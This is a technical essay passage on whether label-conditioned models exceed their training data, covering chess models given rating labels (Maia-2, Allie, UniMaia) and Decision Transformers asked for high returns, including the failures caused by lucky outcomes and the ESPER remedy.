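Abreu and colleagues state that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources has even in part. Every correct answer in their experiments is either a fact that some expert knew or a combination of two such facts. Combining known facts can still be valuable, since a useful connection between two fields may go unnoticed for years. But if no expert knew where Glimmerhold died, and nothing else in the data implied it, the model could only guess.

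## Chess models told what rating to play at

The chess models and simulated experts discussed so far had no quality labels. Other chess models take a rating as input and predict what a player with that rating would do. Because chess strength is measurable, we can compare the requested rating with the model's actual strength. In the most thorough test, the two agreed well for ordinary players' ratings, but near the top the model played more than 350 points below the requested rating unless it could also search ahead.

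### How a rating enters the network

Maia-2 replaces the nine original Maia networks with a single one. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) describes the network as taking a board position and a rating category for each player. Each of the 11 categories, which run from below 1100 to 2000 and above, has its own learned vector, a list of numbers that alters how the network processes the board. The top category groups players rated 2000 with the best players on the site, so the model learns an average of them. Users cannot select a higher category, so the design rules out label extrapolation.

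Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced, has no categories. Giving every rating its own vector would leave few games for each, and the network would have no way of knowing that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same. Allie therefore learns only two vectors, a "weak" one for a rating of 500 and a "strong" one for 3000. For any rating k, it blends them:

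e(k) = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

Allie represents each player's rating as a blend of a weak component and a strong one. A rating of 1750 is half weak and half strong, while 2500 is 20% weak and 80% strong. The two players' blends come before the list of moves, so every prediction can depend on them. The researchers trained Allie on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, sampled roughly equally from each 100-point rating band.

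Maia-3, the human-imitating version of the system in *Chessformer*, uses the same blend with endpoints of 0 and 5000, so γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

Neither formula stops a user from entering 4000. In Allie, γ becomes −0.4, and the result is

e(4000) = 1.4 × e_strong − 0.4 × e_weak

This point lies beyond the strong vector, on the side away from the weak one. In Maia-3, γ is 0.2, which gives a blend of 20% weak and 80% strong, but the strong vector represents a rating of 4000, which no human game has. That rating is the theoretical maximum on Lichess, and *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) puts the highest observed ratings at about 3400.

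A request for 4000 is label extrapolation in both models, like the earlier request for an essay worth a 12, even though Maia-3 has wider endpoints. Both formulas place ratings along a straight line, and training uses only the part of the line that human ratings cover. *Chessformer* calls the strong vector "engine-level", but that vector, for a rating of 5000, is determined by extending the line beyond the human ratings.

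### Requested and delivered strength

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie and the original Maia networks on Lichess in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The basic version of Allie received its opponent's rating as its label and sampled moves at a temperature of 1. If the label worked perfectly, this version would score 50% against everyone. Another version always received a label of 2500 and played the most likely move. The other two versions added search. The researchers used the scores to calculate performance ratings, which estimate how strong a player must be to achieve a given result against opponents of known strength.

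| Version | Requested rating | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest network | Opponent's, up to 1900 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled moves | Opponent's | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most likely move | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with fixed search | Opponent's | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | Opponent's | 1196 | 2528 |

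Without search, Allie came within 34 points of its weakest opponents and was roughly evenly matched with players up to about 2100, but it scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. The rating label therefore controls strength well over much of the range, but at the highest ratings the model plays below the level requested.

If a model matched the move probabilities of the 2500-rated players in its training data in every position, it would play as well as they do. The real network falls 364 points short, and the researchers observed that it gives away pieces in ways that strong players do not. The training penalty may be partly responsible, because it counts every move equally even though a single blunder can decide a game.

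Always choosing the most likely move brought the performance against 2500-rated players from 2136 to 2260. Since both versions had a label of about 2500 in those games, the gain of 124 points comes from removing the randomness of sampling. ChessFormer 1000 gained 450 to 500 points over its cap in a similar way. The smaller gain here fits the suggestion that strong players know and calculate things that a vote cannot supply. (The figure of 1799 against 1100-rated players tells us little, because under the rules of the International Chess Federation even a perfect score against them would give a performance of only about 1900.)

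Performance ratings against the strongest opponents may also be too high. The original Maia trained on 1900-rated players had an earlier blitz rating of 1686, so it should score about 1% against someone rated 2500, yet it scored 12.5% against players above 2400. Perhaps strong players experiment more or concentrate less when they know they are playing a program. If so, 2136 overstates the strength of Allie without search. The comparison between versions is more reliable, since they all faced opponents from the same pool.

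Even at face value, no version surpassed the best players in its training data. Allie's performance of 2528 was above the average of its data, but it learned from blitz games across the whole range of Lichess ratings, including players well above 2600. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe this performance as grandmaster strength, which also needs some caution because Lichess ratings run higher than official ones. Siu and Istead add 500 points to official ratings to make the two roughly comparable.

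### What search adds to imitation

A game record contains the moves that strong players chose but not the calculation behind them. A network trained to imitate them has to predict each move in a single pass through its layers, whether the player spent one second or thirty on it.

Allie's search makes up for some of this when the model plays. The network also learned from the same games to predict who will win from a given position and how long a human would think about the next move, and the search uses both predictions. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network estimates who is winning there, and the program averages this estimate into the value of every move along the line. It then repeats this with another line.

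Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, gives the rule by which Allie's search chooses the next move to explore. At each position, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimate for the move so far, P(a) is the probability that the imitating network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. At first, P(a) has a large influence, so the search concentrates on moves that a human would consider. As tries accumulate, the second term shrinks for the moves already examined, and Q(a) matters more.

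This allows search to correct an error that a vote would repeat. In the earlier example of a tempting mistake that half of all players make, the search also tries the mistake early. If the opponent's reply wins a piece, the estimate for that line drops and other moves overtake it. The network only needs to recognise the bad position that follows, not the mistake in advance. Search still depends partly on the data, because it may never try a move with a very low P(a).

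Allie explores only about 50 lines per move on average, while the strongest engines examine tens of thousands to millions of positions. The fixed version always explores 50, while the adaptive version explores more in positions where the network predicts a human would think longer. Against 2500-rated players, the adaptive version performed at a rating of 2528 and the fixed version at 2318, with the same average amount of search. Adaptive search also predicted the moves of players rated about 2300 and above better than the basic network did, which suggests that it reproduces something strong players do.

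Against 1100-rated players, the same search added only 62 points. There the network is predicting games between weak players, in which a small advantage often doesn't lead to a win, and this may limit how much the search can gain from its predictions. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues wanted to match human opponents rather than beat them, so they had no reason to test much more search. It remains open whether more search would take Allie past the best players in its data.

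Carlson provides separate evidence that models trained to imitate human moves lack calculation at the highest ratings. In Matilda, a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network learns to use both Maia-3's output and Stockfish's evaluations to predict the human's move. Prediction error (cross-entropy) fell by 0.46% for players rated 2500 to 2600, 4.3% for those rated 2800 to 2900, and 21.9% for those above 3000. Carlson attributed the gains above 2800 to Stockfish's evaluations after comparing results with and without them on the same training data.

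Even for players rated above 3000, Maia-3's 16 candidate moves included the one the human played 99.7% of the time, though the network often ranked it too low. These results are about predicting human moves, not playing strength. The group above 3000 contains only 105 players, although prediction improved for 91% of them.

Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered Lichess data above a rating of 3000 came from declared computer accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. Carlson removed these accounts. With them included, a label of 3000 would largely mean "play like an engine", and a model given that label could play better than any human without surpassing the best examples in its training data.

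### Ratings outside the training range

UniMaia provides a test of ratings missing from the training data, but only low ones. Its instructions are written as text, such as a statement that White is an anonymous player rated 1500. Its core is a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Siu and Istead froze this network and trained a second one to process the instructions and add corrections to the engine's calculations. The corrections start at zero, so before training UniMaia chooses the same moves as the engine network. It then learns from human games when and how to choose differently.

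Siu and Istead entered ratings from 0 to 3400 into UniMaia and recorded the probabilities of the leading moves. Within the training range, these probabilities mostly changed smoothly with the rating. Lichess had a minimum rating of 600 when the training games were played, so the training data included no lower ratings. When the requested rating was far below 600, the model partly went back to stronger play.

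Siu and Istead think the frozen engine is the likely reason. To imitate a player rated 700, the corrections must shift the move probabilities far from the engine's. The network has never learned what correction to make for a rating of 100, and if the one it produces is too small or points in the wrong direction, the engine's strong moves regain some of their probability. Consistent with this explanation, UniMaia's internal state in 256 test positions tended to be closer to the original engine's when the players were higher rated (a correlation of about 0.40), which suggests that strong play needs less correction. A direct test would be to repeat the experiment with a frozen network that plays badly. If the explanation is right, unfamiliar ratings should then produce weaker play.

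The result shows that a trend learned inside the training range can reverse outside it. It also makes tests at ratings above that range harder to interpret. If UniMaia played better there than every human in its data, the obvious explanation would be the engine, which learned chess from self-play rather than human games.

Siu and Istead's ratings stop at 3400, roughly where the human data stop too. In the matches with Allie, the requested ratings followed the opponents' ratings, which reached about 2600. Neither study therefore tests labels above the human range. A fairly simple test would be to have Allie play the same opponents with labels of 3000, 3500 and 4000, without search and at the same temperature. Allie already plays far below 2500 when given a label of 2500, so there is little reason to expect a label of 4000 to make it play better than the best humans, but only the experiment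 could show whether such a label raises its strength at all.

The effect of a written instruction also depends on its wording. UniMaia's move probabilities changed noticeably when Siu and Istead added a full stop to the instruction "Open with the English Opening". If a model plays better or worse after an unusual request, the change may therefore have little to do with the quality requested.

### A game header with famous names

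General language models can also receive a chess label as text. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, can continue the record of a chess game. Such records usually begin with a header that gives the players' names and ratings, which can act as a quality label. Siu and Istead tested a header from code that accompanied a 2023 blog post by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. It names two former world champions, Magnus Carlsen as White, rated 2900, and Garry Kasparov as Black, rated 2800. Carlsen's highest official rating is slightly lower, at 2882, but online games carry ratings above 3000, so the number 2900 is unlikely to be new to the model.

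Siu and Istead compared this header with one that left out the names and gave the players' real ratings. They measured how often the model's move matched the one that the human had played:

| Test games | Carlsen and Kasparov header | Real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess blitz games, wide range of ratings | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Players rated 900 to 1100 | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| Games played in person, 2020–2024 | 55.3% | 55.1% |

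The header makes very little difference. If it made the model play like Carlsen, the model should match 1000-rated players' moves much less often. The Leela network that UniMaia builds on matched them only 32.5% of the time. One likely reason is that the moves already in the record also show how good the players are. After twenty moves of weak chess, a model trained to continue text is likely to predict another weak move, whatever names are in the header. The header might have a larger effect in a game where the model chooses all the moves for one side from the start. Siu and Istead did not measure playing strength, so their results don't show how well the model would play in such a game.

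OpenAI's researchers reportedly said that the only chess games they included in pretraining were those with players rated 1800 or higher. It is unclear whether this applied to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. If it did, the model would have learned mostly from good players and could play competently without a special header. I doubt that it saw only strong games, because its match rate for players rated 900 to 1100 was 44.6%, slightly above the 44.1% of the original Maia, which learned from players of about that level. Its training data may have included weaker games from elsewhere on the web. Either way, good play after a header with famous names would show only that the model can reproduce strong chess from its data.

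### What the label changes inside the network

A model that plays badly under a low rating label may lack the ability to play better, or it may have the ability and not use it. Jiao and colleagues examined this in Maia-2 by collecting more than a million positions in which the model blunders at its lowest rating category, finds the best move at its highest, and switches only once as the rating rises. The position and the network stay the same, so only the label can account for the difference.

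They trained a probe for each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal state whether the concept is present on the board. The probes' accuracy averaged about 96% and typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. So when Maia-2 plays like a beginner and leaves a piece hanging, its internal state usually still encodes the threat.

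They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into move probabilities. On held-out positions, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% for ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% for ratings between 1800 and 1999. A last layer trained solely on internal states from the highest rating band still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. The internal states under the low label therefore contained the information needed for the better move, in a form that also worked for the high label.

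In another experiment, strengthening the internal features associated with a concept, without retraining the network, raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for strengthening random features. This effect is weaker, but it supports the same explanation.

To get the 82.8%, the researchers trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts and tested each layer on positions where its concept mattered. This gave the model a hint about which concept matters, which a player doesn't get, so the figure doesn't measure how well Maia-2 could play whole games. On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original one.

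Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how the requested rating changes processing inside Maia-3. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the score of a move. When the requested rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that affected the score lay deeper in the network on average. The shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and slightly over half a layer for forks by other pieces. A higher label therefore changes how the network processes the same position, perhaps by making more use of results from earlier layers. For rook forks, the shift was 0.11 layers between ratings of 700 and 800 but only 0.01 between 2400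 and 2500. If this levelling off continues, raising the label further would shift the depth little, though depth is not a measure of playing strength.

Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which Maia-2 already found the best move at its highest rating, and used that move as the target for retraining. The retrained layers could therefore recover what the model does at its best, but the experiment could not reveal anything better. Its evidence of hidden knowledge under a low label does not support the conclusion that the model also has unused knowledge at its highest label.

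The two cases also differ because of how Maia-2 is trained. It uses one set of weights for every rating, so the knowledge it needs to imitate players above 2000 is still in the network when the label is 1100. Training does not similarly reward knowledge that only a much better player would use, though the model might pick up some anyway, for instance by combining what different strong players know. To look for such knowledge, researchers could take positions in which the model errs even at its highest rating, train a new final layer on the best moves in some of them, and test it on the rest. Success would suggest that the internal state contains information that no available label brings out, although the correct moves used in retraining would also have taught the model something new.

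## Decision Transformers asked for higher returns than their data contain

None of the chess studies tried a rating above the human range. Researchers have tried the equivalent in video games and simulated robotics, because a Decision Transformer accepts any number as its target return. Chen and colleagues asked theirs for a higher return than the best episode in its data had earned. They cite one Atari game, Seaquest, as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate, but their published numbers support a weaker claim.

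### How the model chooses an action

The setting is offline reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn from a fixed collection of recorded episodes and cannot try anything out for itself. Writing R for the return-to-go, s for the state and a for the action, an episode of T steps becomes the sequence

R1, s1, a1, R2, s2, a2, …, RT, sT, aT

The network's input is the last K steps, or 3K tokens, since each step has a return-to-go, a state and an action. K is 20 for most of the robot tasks and 30 or 50 for the Atari games. Separate layers turn the returns, states and actions into vectors, and the network adds a time-step vector to each. A GPT-style transformer then predicts each action from the tokens before it, including the current return-to-go and state.

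The training loss measures only how well the network predicts the recorded actions. For the robots, whose actions are continuous, it is the average of (predicted action − recorded action)². For Atari, it is the cross-entropy. Neither formula includes a term for how good an action is, so the network is trained to fit a bad player's action under a low label as much as a good player's action under a high one.

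To have a Decision Transformer play Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall, the user enters a target return of 90, roughly the highest in the data. The program subtracts each reward from the target, so a first reward of 1 lowers it to 89.

This subtraction has two side effects. If the agent falls behind, its label may still be 80 near the end of a game, when no player in the data went on to earn that much. The label is then outside the range of the data, even though the original target was within it. If the agent does well and reaches the target, the label drops to zero, and the network starts to imitate players who were about to earn nothing more. A target can therefore limit the agent's score, and raising it may improve play just by removing that limit.

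The earlier steps in the sequence matter too. With K = 1, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout, where a professional player scores 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent actions help the network identify which player it is imitating. If so, those actions serve as a second quality label, as the earlier moves in a chess record may.

### Short paths from random walks

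The paper's introductory example is a graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal node, so the return is minus the length of the path. The training data are 1,000 ten-step random walks.

Here the model also predicts the return-to-go, so the user does not set a target. The program tilts this prediction towards short paths by multiplying the probability of a path of length k by (11 − k)^10. A three-step path gets a weight of 8^10, about 110 times the weight of a six-step path, 5^10. If the model predicts that 2% of walks from the current node will reach the goal in three steps and 20% in six, the program will request three steps about 11 times as often as six. A length to which the model assigns zero probability stays at zero. The program thus favors the highest returns among those the model predicts are possible, without label extrapolation.

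The resulting paths were nearly as short as the true shortest ones. Of these paths, 15.8% were not segments of any walk in the data, and Chen and colleagues attribute them to stitching. Suppose the only walk from node A went through B, C and D to the goal, while another walk went from E through B straight to the goal. The data contain only a four-step route from A, so the model sets that as its target and moves to B. There it predicts the return again. Because the data include a one-step route from B, it can now target one step and go straight to the goal. The new path takes two steps instead of four. If the program had set a target of −4 at A and then only subtracted rewards, the target at B would have been −3 and the model would have followed the longer walk.

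Stitching can therefore beat the best example from a given start without any label from outside the data, though Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the new paths were shorter than every recorded walk from the same node. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The paper's "edge sparsity coefficient" probably means that one in ten of the possible links exists. If so, the graph has about 38 links, and 10,000 random steps would cross each about 260 times on average. Real data rarely have such coverage, and failures from missing combinations are common.

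### The Seaquest result

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues took their Atari data from 1% of the saved experience of DQN, a program that had learned each game by trial and error. This gave them 500,000 steps per game. They varied the target return over a wide range and recorded the average return the model achieved. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. In Pong and in the robot tasks HalfCheetah and Walker, the achieved return matched the target almost exactly, while on some other tasks it levelled off as the target kept rising.

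For Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots at enemies and rescues divers, the paper states that "we can prompt the Decision Transformer with higher returns" than the best episode in the data. This describes the return the user requested, and does not establish that requesting a higher return improved play, let alone that play exceeded the best episode.

The Seaquest figures in the paper's appendix do not reliably show that the model was asked for, or achieved, a higher return than any in its data. The appendix gives the target as 1,450, about five times the highest return in the data, which implies a highest return of about 290. The model averaged 1,129, almost four times that. But a clone of the same data without any return label averaged 969, and an ordinary imitator is very unlikely to average three times the best episode it has seen, so the highest return was probably well above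 290.

More likely, the two numbers are in different units. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) used the same DQN recordings and reports that they store every reward clipped to between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues' published code computes returns by adding up the stored rewards. A maximum of 290 would then mean about 290 rewarded events, however many points each earned in the game. Early in Seaquest, hitting an enemy earns 20 points, so a score of 1,129 corresponds to roughly 56 events. If the units do differ in this way, the model performed far below the best episode in its data.

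The units may also explain why the high target helped. The paper does not mention clipping or say which rewards the program subtracts during play. If it subtracts the game's own points, a target of 290 would reach zero after about 15 hits and a target of 1,450 after about 72. The higher target would then help by keeping the label from reaching zero too early, even if the model had learned nothing about play better than its data. Pong avoids this problem because its points are already −1 or 1. Its target was 20, about the maximum in the data, and the model averaged 17.1.

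Results from two other settings suggest that very high targets do not generally help. In Qbert, the target was again about five times the maximum in the data, and the model scored 15.4, compared with 17.3 for the clone without a label. Both scores varied so much between training runs that the difference means little. Chen and colleagues set the target at expert level for most of the robot tasks, but they found that half that level worked better for HalfCheetah, because its data contained lower returns relative to the other tasks.

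### What the label adds to filtering

Besides the comparison with imitation of the top 10%, mentioned in the first section, Chen and colleagues also trained clones without labels on the top 25% of the data by return, the top 40%, and all of it.

| Task | With return label | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks, average of eight data sets | 54.9 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
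| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

(The paper prints 56.1 for the labelled model on the robot tasks, but its eight individual scores average 54.9.)

On the robot tasks, filtering has a small advantage, though choosing the best fraction requires testing the clones in the environment. Both methods help more when the episodes vary more in quality, because both work by selecting the better ones. In the "medium" data sets, a single player of fixed strength produced every episode, and the labelled model scored 67.6 on Hopper and 74.0 on Walker, compared with 63.9 and 77.3 for a clone of all the data. In the "medium-replay" sets, which record a player while it was still learning, the labelled model scored 82.7 and 66.6, compared with 27.6 and 36.9 for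 the clone.

The Atari data are so scarce that filtering them hurts, and conditioning on return gives better results than any clone in three of the four games. The gain over the clone trained on all the data is large in Breakout and moderate in Pong. In Seaquest, the game cited for extrapolation, the Decision Transformer scores 2.5 and that clone scores 2.1, with spreads between training runs of 0.4 and 0.3 respectively.

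Another experiment, Key-to-Door, shows how much a model can gain from selection alone. The agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the labelled model succeeded 94.6% of the time, and a model that cloned only the successful episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time. Both far surpassed the random play that generated their data, which counts as transcendence, but neither could surpass the best example, since an episode either succeeds or fails.

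### Letting the model propose its own target

Lee and colleagues trained one network on 41 Atari games, using 100 million steps of DQN's experience per game, from its first attempts to its best play. A fixed target return would be awkward because a good return in one game is a poor one in another. They therefore had the model predict the return before each action, as in the graph example. The observation has to come before the return in the sequence so that the prediction can depend on what is on the screen.

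The program then samples a return R with a log-probability of

log p(R | history) + 10 × (R + 20) / 120

up to a constant. The possible returns run from −20 to 100, and every extra 12 points multiplies the probability by about 2.7. If the model gives a return of 20 a probability of 10% and a return of 50 a probability of 1%, the second gets a bonus about 12 times as large and becomes slightly more likely than the first. The program also discards the least likely returns before sampling. It repeats the procedure at every step, so a lucky or unlucky stretch does not leave the agent with a label that no longer fits its situation.

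The model averaged 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for its training data. Both numbers are means over the middle half of the scores, which keeps a few extreme games from dominating. The model beat its data on average, but these figures don't show whether it beat the best stage of DQN's training. Only the network with 200 million parameters reached 126%, and it was too expensive to train more than once. Five training runs of a network with 40 million parameters averaged 95%, below the data.

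In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues measured the model's three highest-scoring attempts at each game against the best score in the training data. The model scored well above that best score in a number of games, but not all. Average scores were based on 16 attempts per game, and if scores are normally distributed, the best three of 16 would average about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. So the comparison does not show that the model's typical play was better than the best demonstration.

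It may still be a demanding test, because DQN had thousands of attempts at each game, but that depends on what "best score" means. The recordings contain only clipped rewards, so the real scores must have come from somewhere else, and the paper does not give their source. If they are averages from DQN's training logs, the model's best attempts were compared with averages. If they are scores from single episodes, the model beat the best example in those games, using labels from the range found in the data.

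The effect of the return label is easier to isolate, because Lee and colleagues also trained a network of the same size without returns and sampled its actions in the same way. These are some of the average scores:

| Game | With sampled returns | Without returns |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 3,105,342 | 4,238 |
| Demon Attack | 23,768 | 7,871 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 |
| Breakout | 291 | 186 |
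| Qbert | 13,734 | 11,277 |
| Carnival | 2,214 | 2,987 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 |

Returns helped in most of the 41 games, 31 according to the paper's text and 35 according to its full table of averages. Cloning improved when Lee and colleagues kept only the top 10% of episodes, but the 40-million-parameter model trained with returns on all the data still did better. It also did better than the same model trained only on the top 10%, so poor episodes helped even with far more data than in the 2021 Atari experiments.

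Sampling does not determine which return to request in each game. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* presents a method that calculates a target return for each game from the rewards in the recorded games, without further training, and reports better play across a wide range of Atari games.

### Where return conditioning stands now

The scores from 2021 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. The main rivals at the time were value-based methods, which learn to estimate the return Q(s, a) expected after taking action a in state s, and then favour actions with high estimates. One reason to prefer Decision Transformers was their performance when rewards are sparse. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of the episode on one Hopper data set, the score of the value-based method CQL fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's went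 from 107.6 to 107.3.

That advantage may not need a return label either. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared the Decision Transformer with filtered cloning, which trains a simple network on only the better episodes. Filtered cloning matched or beat the Decision Transformer on robotic manipulation and locomotion tasks with sparse rewards. The transformer may also be unnecessary. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small conventional network with a return label matches the Decision Transformer on most of the standard locomotion data sets.

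Conditioning on success improves on the data more cautiously than value-based methods do. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) finds that imitating successful episodes is a conservative improvement, provided that the definition of success matches the real goal, and that it becomes too conservative when actions have little influence on the outcome. For example, suppose players choose equally often between action A, which succeeds 52% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 48% of the time. By Bayes' rule, 52% of the successes used A, so a model conditioned on success chooses A 52% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.08%. A method that knew both values would always choose A and succeed 52% of the time. With success rates of 90% and 10%, conditioning reaches 82%, much closer to the possible 90%.

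The caution helps when the value estimates are poor. A method that picks the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one it has overestimated. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why value-based methods need safeguards that Decision Transformer does not.

Recent methods for choosing the label mostly try to keep it within the range of returns the data support. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) trains a second model to predict a high return that is still achievable from the current state. A setting called α controls how far into the upper tail of the returns this prediction goes. Increasing α improved performance at first, but at 0.999 one version of the method stopped improving, and the other produced extreme labels that could make performance worse. This is close to a direct test of higher labels, and the results suggest that they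 help up to roughly the best return the data support and can do harm beyond it. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that having to set a target return can also add considerably to the work of tuning if nobody knows the right value in advance.

Discovering an action better than any in the data is a different problem from stitching known actions together. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, using an environment with a single state, where action a earns a reward of 1 − a². The best action is zero, but the data contain only actions above 0.5 or below −0.5, so no example earns more than 0.75. The Decision Transformer had little ability to produce actions outside those ranges, and replacing its fixed target with a predicted one did not solve the problem.

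A learned value function did. Lin and colleagues start from the action the transformer proposes and repeatedly move it in the direction in which Q increases:

new a = a + η × (slope of Q at a)

If Q matched the true reward, its slope would be −2a. With a step size η of 0.1, an action of 0.6 would become 0.48, which earns about 0.77, more than any example. The method works here because the reward is smooth and the value function correctly estimates it in the gap between the examples. If the true reward had a sudden dip between −0.5 and 0.5, the same data would lead to the same steps, which would end in the dip. On standard robot and maze tasks, adding these steps to an existing return-conditioned model improved its scores in every environment but one.

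*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses a value function in training by aligning the return label with it. On HalfCheetah data from a single medium-strength player, the method scored 65.5. With its perturbation scale set to zero, it scored 42.84, almost the same as the original Decision Transformer (42.6) and a plain clone (43.1). An average so far above a clone of the only source is good evidence of transcendence, but it depends on a component that the 2021 model did not have.

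The same paper also tests a simulated running robot at target speeds far above the usual range of 0 to 3. The model was trained on a mixture of medium and expert episodes, and according to the paper, that variety enabled it to run at speeds above 10. The targets are extreme for the benchmark, but the training data probably already included fast running.

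## Why asking for a high return can fail

The Atari games and simulated robots of the previous section are almost deterministic, so an action in a given situation nearly always has the same result. Where results depend more on chance, asking for a high return can produce worse behaviour than asking for a moderate one. Asking for a high return can also fail without any randomness, if no episode in the data combines the right actions or too few do for the model to learn from them.

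### High returns that came from luck

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe action that always returns 6 and a gamble that returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. If the data contain 500 episodes of each, about 50 episodes have a return of 10, and all of them used the gamble. A perfectly fitted model therefore gambles every time it is asked for a return of 10. Its average return is 1, less than the 3.5 that a plain clone of the data would average. When asked for 6, the model always takes the safe action and gets 6. When asked for 0, the worst return in the data, it gambles just as it does when asked for 10, because only the gamble produced zeros.

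Asking for a high return can fail because the model weights actions by Bayes' rule. As *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, the rule favours the actions that led to the target return over those that did not. This weighting ignores the returns that the same actions produced the rest of the time. More data or a larger network cannot help, because they only bring the model closer to this weighting.

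The same problem arises if we weight every episode by e^(return/τ) instead of demanding one exact return. Better episodes then count for more, especially when τ is small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that exact inference with these weights produces risk-seeking behaviour, because it treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could cause them. With τ = 1, the gamble scores ln(0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^0), or about 7.7, while the safe action scores 6, so an agent that started out indifferent would gamble about 85% of the time. The standard correction holds the odds of chance events fixed and averages over them, which reduces the gamble's score to 1.

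*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case where asking for even a modest return fails. The data come from a player who picks one of three actions at random. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The last is worse still. A third of the episodes that returned 1 used the second action, so a model asked for 1 takes that action a third of the time and averages −0.17. In the earlier example, asking for 6 worked only because the gamble never returned exactly 6.

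Paster and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model reliably achieves a requested outcome if and only if conditioning on that outcome does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A request for a return of 10 fails this condition because the gamble wins 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time among episodes with that return. A request for 6 meets it because the safe action always returns 6.

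Their repair, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into groups, while another tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the group. Training penalises the first network when the group makes this prediction easier, and rewards it when the group helps to predict the agent's actions. The groups should then reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was. In the example, no episode would be labelled 10 any more. Every gamble would be labelled 1 and every safe action 6, so the highest label would select the better action.

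They tested ESPER on three tasks with random elements, where the best possible average score is 1. The first is the choice among three actions. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column, and part of the data comes from a player who always plays there. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, the agent earns 1 for creating a tile worth 128. The table shows each method's best average score.

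| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL (value-based) | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

(The paper's text puts the Decision Transformer's limit in Connect Four at 0.2, not 0.8. ESPER is ahead on either figure, but the order of the other two methods depends on which is correct.)

In the game 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not improve the return-conditioned model, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns. The average returns that ESPER learned also matched the playing strengths of the two players who produced the data, one random and one expert. In this game, ESPER came close to labeling each example by the quality of the player who produced it rather than the quality of the example itself.

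Sometimes no target return works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two slot machines. One pays 1 on 90% of plays and the other pays 1 on 10%, and both pay 0 otherwise. The player who generated the data used the better machine one time in ten. In 1,000 plays, the data therefore contain about 90 wins from 100 plays on the better machine and about 90 wins from 900 plays on the worse one. Because each machine accounts for half the wins, a model asked for a win chooses each machine half the time and wins 50% of its plays. That is above the 18% in the data but below the possible 90%. The only other return to ask for is a loss, and a model asked for a loss almost always picks the worse machine.

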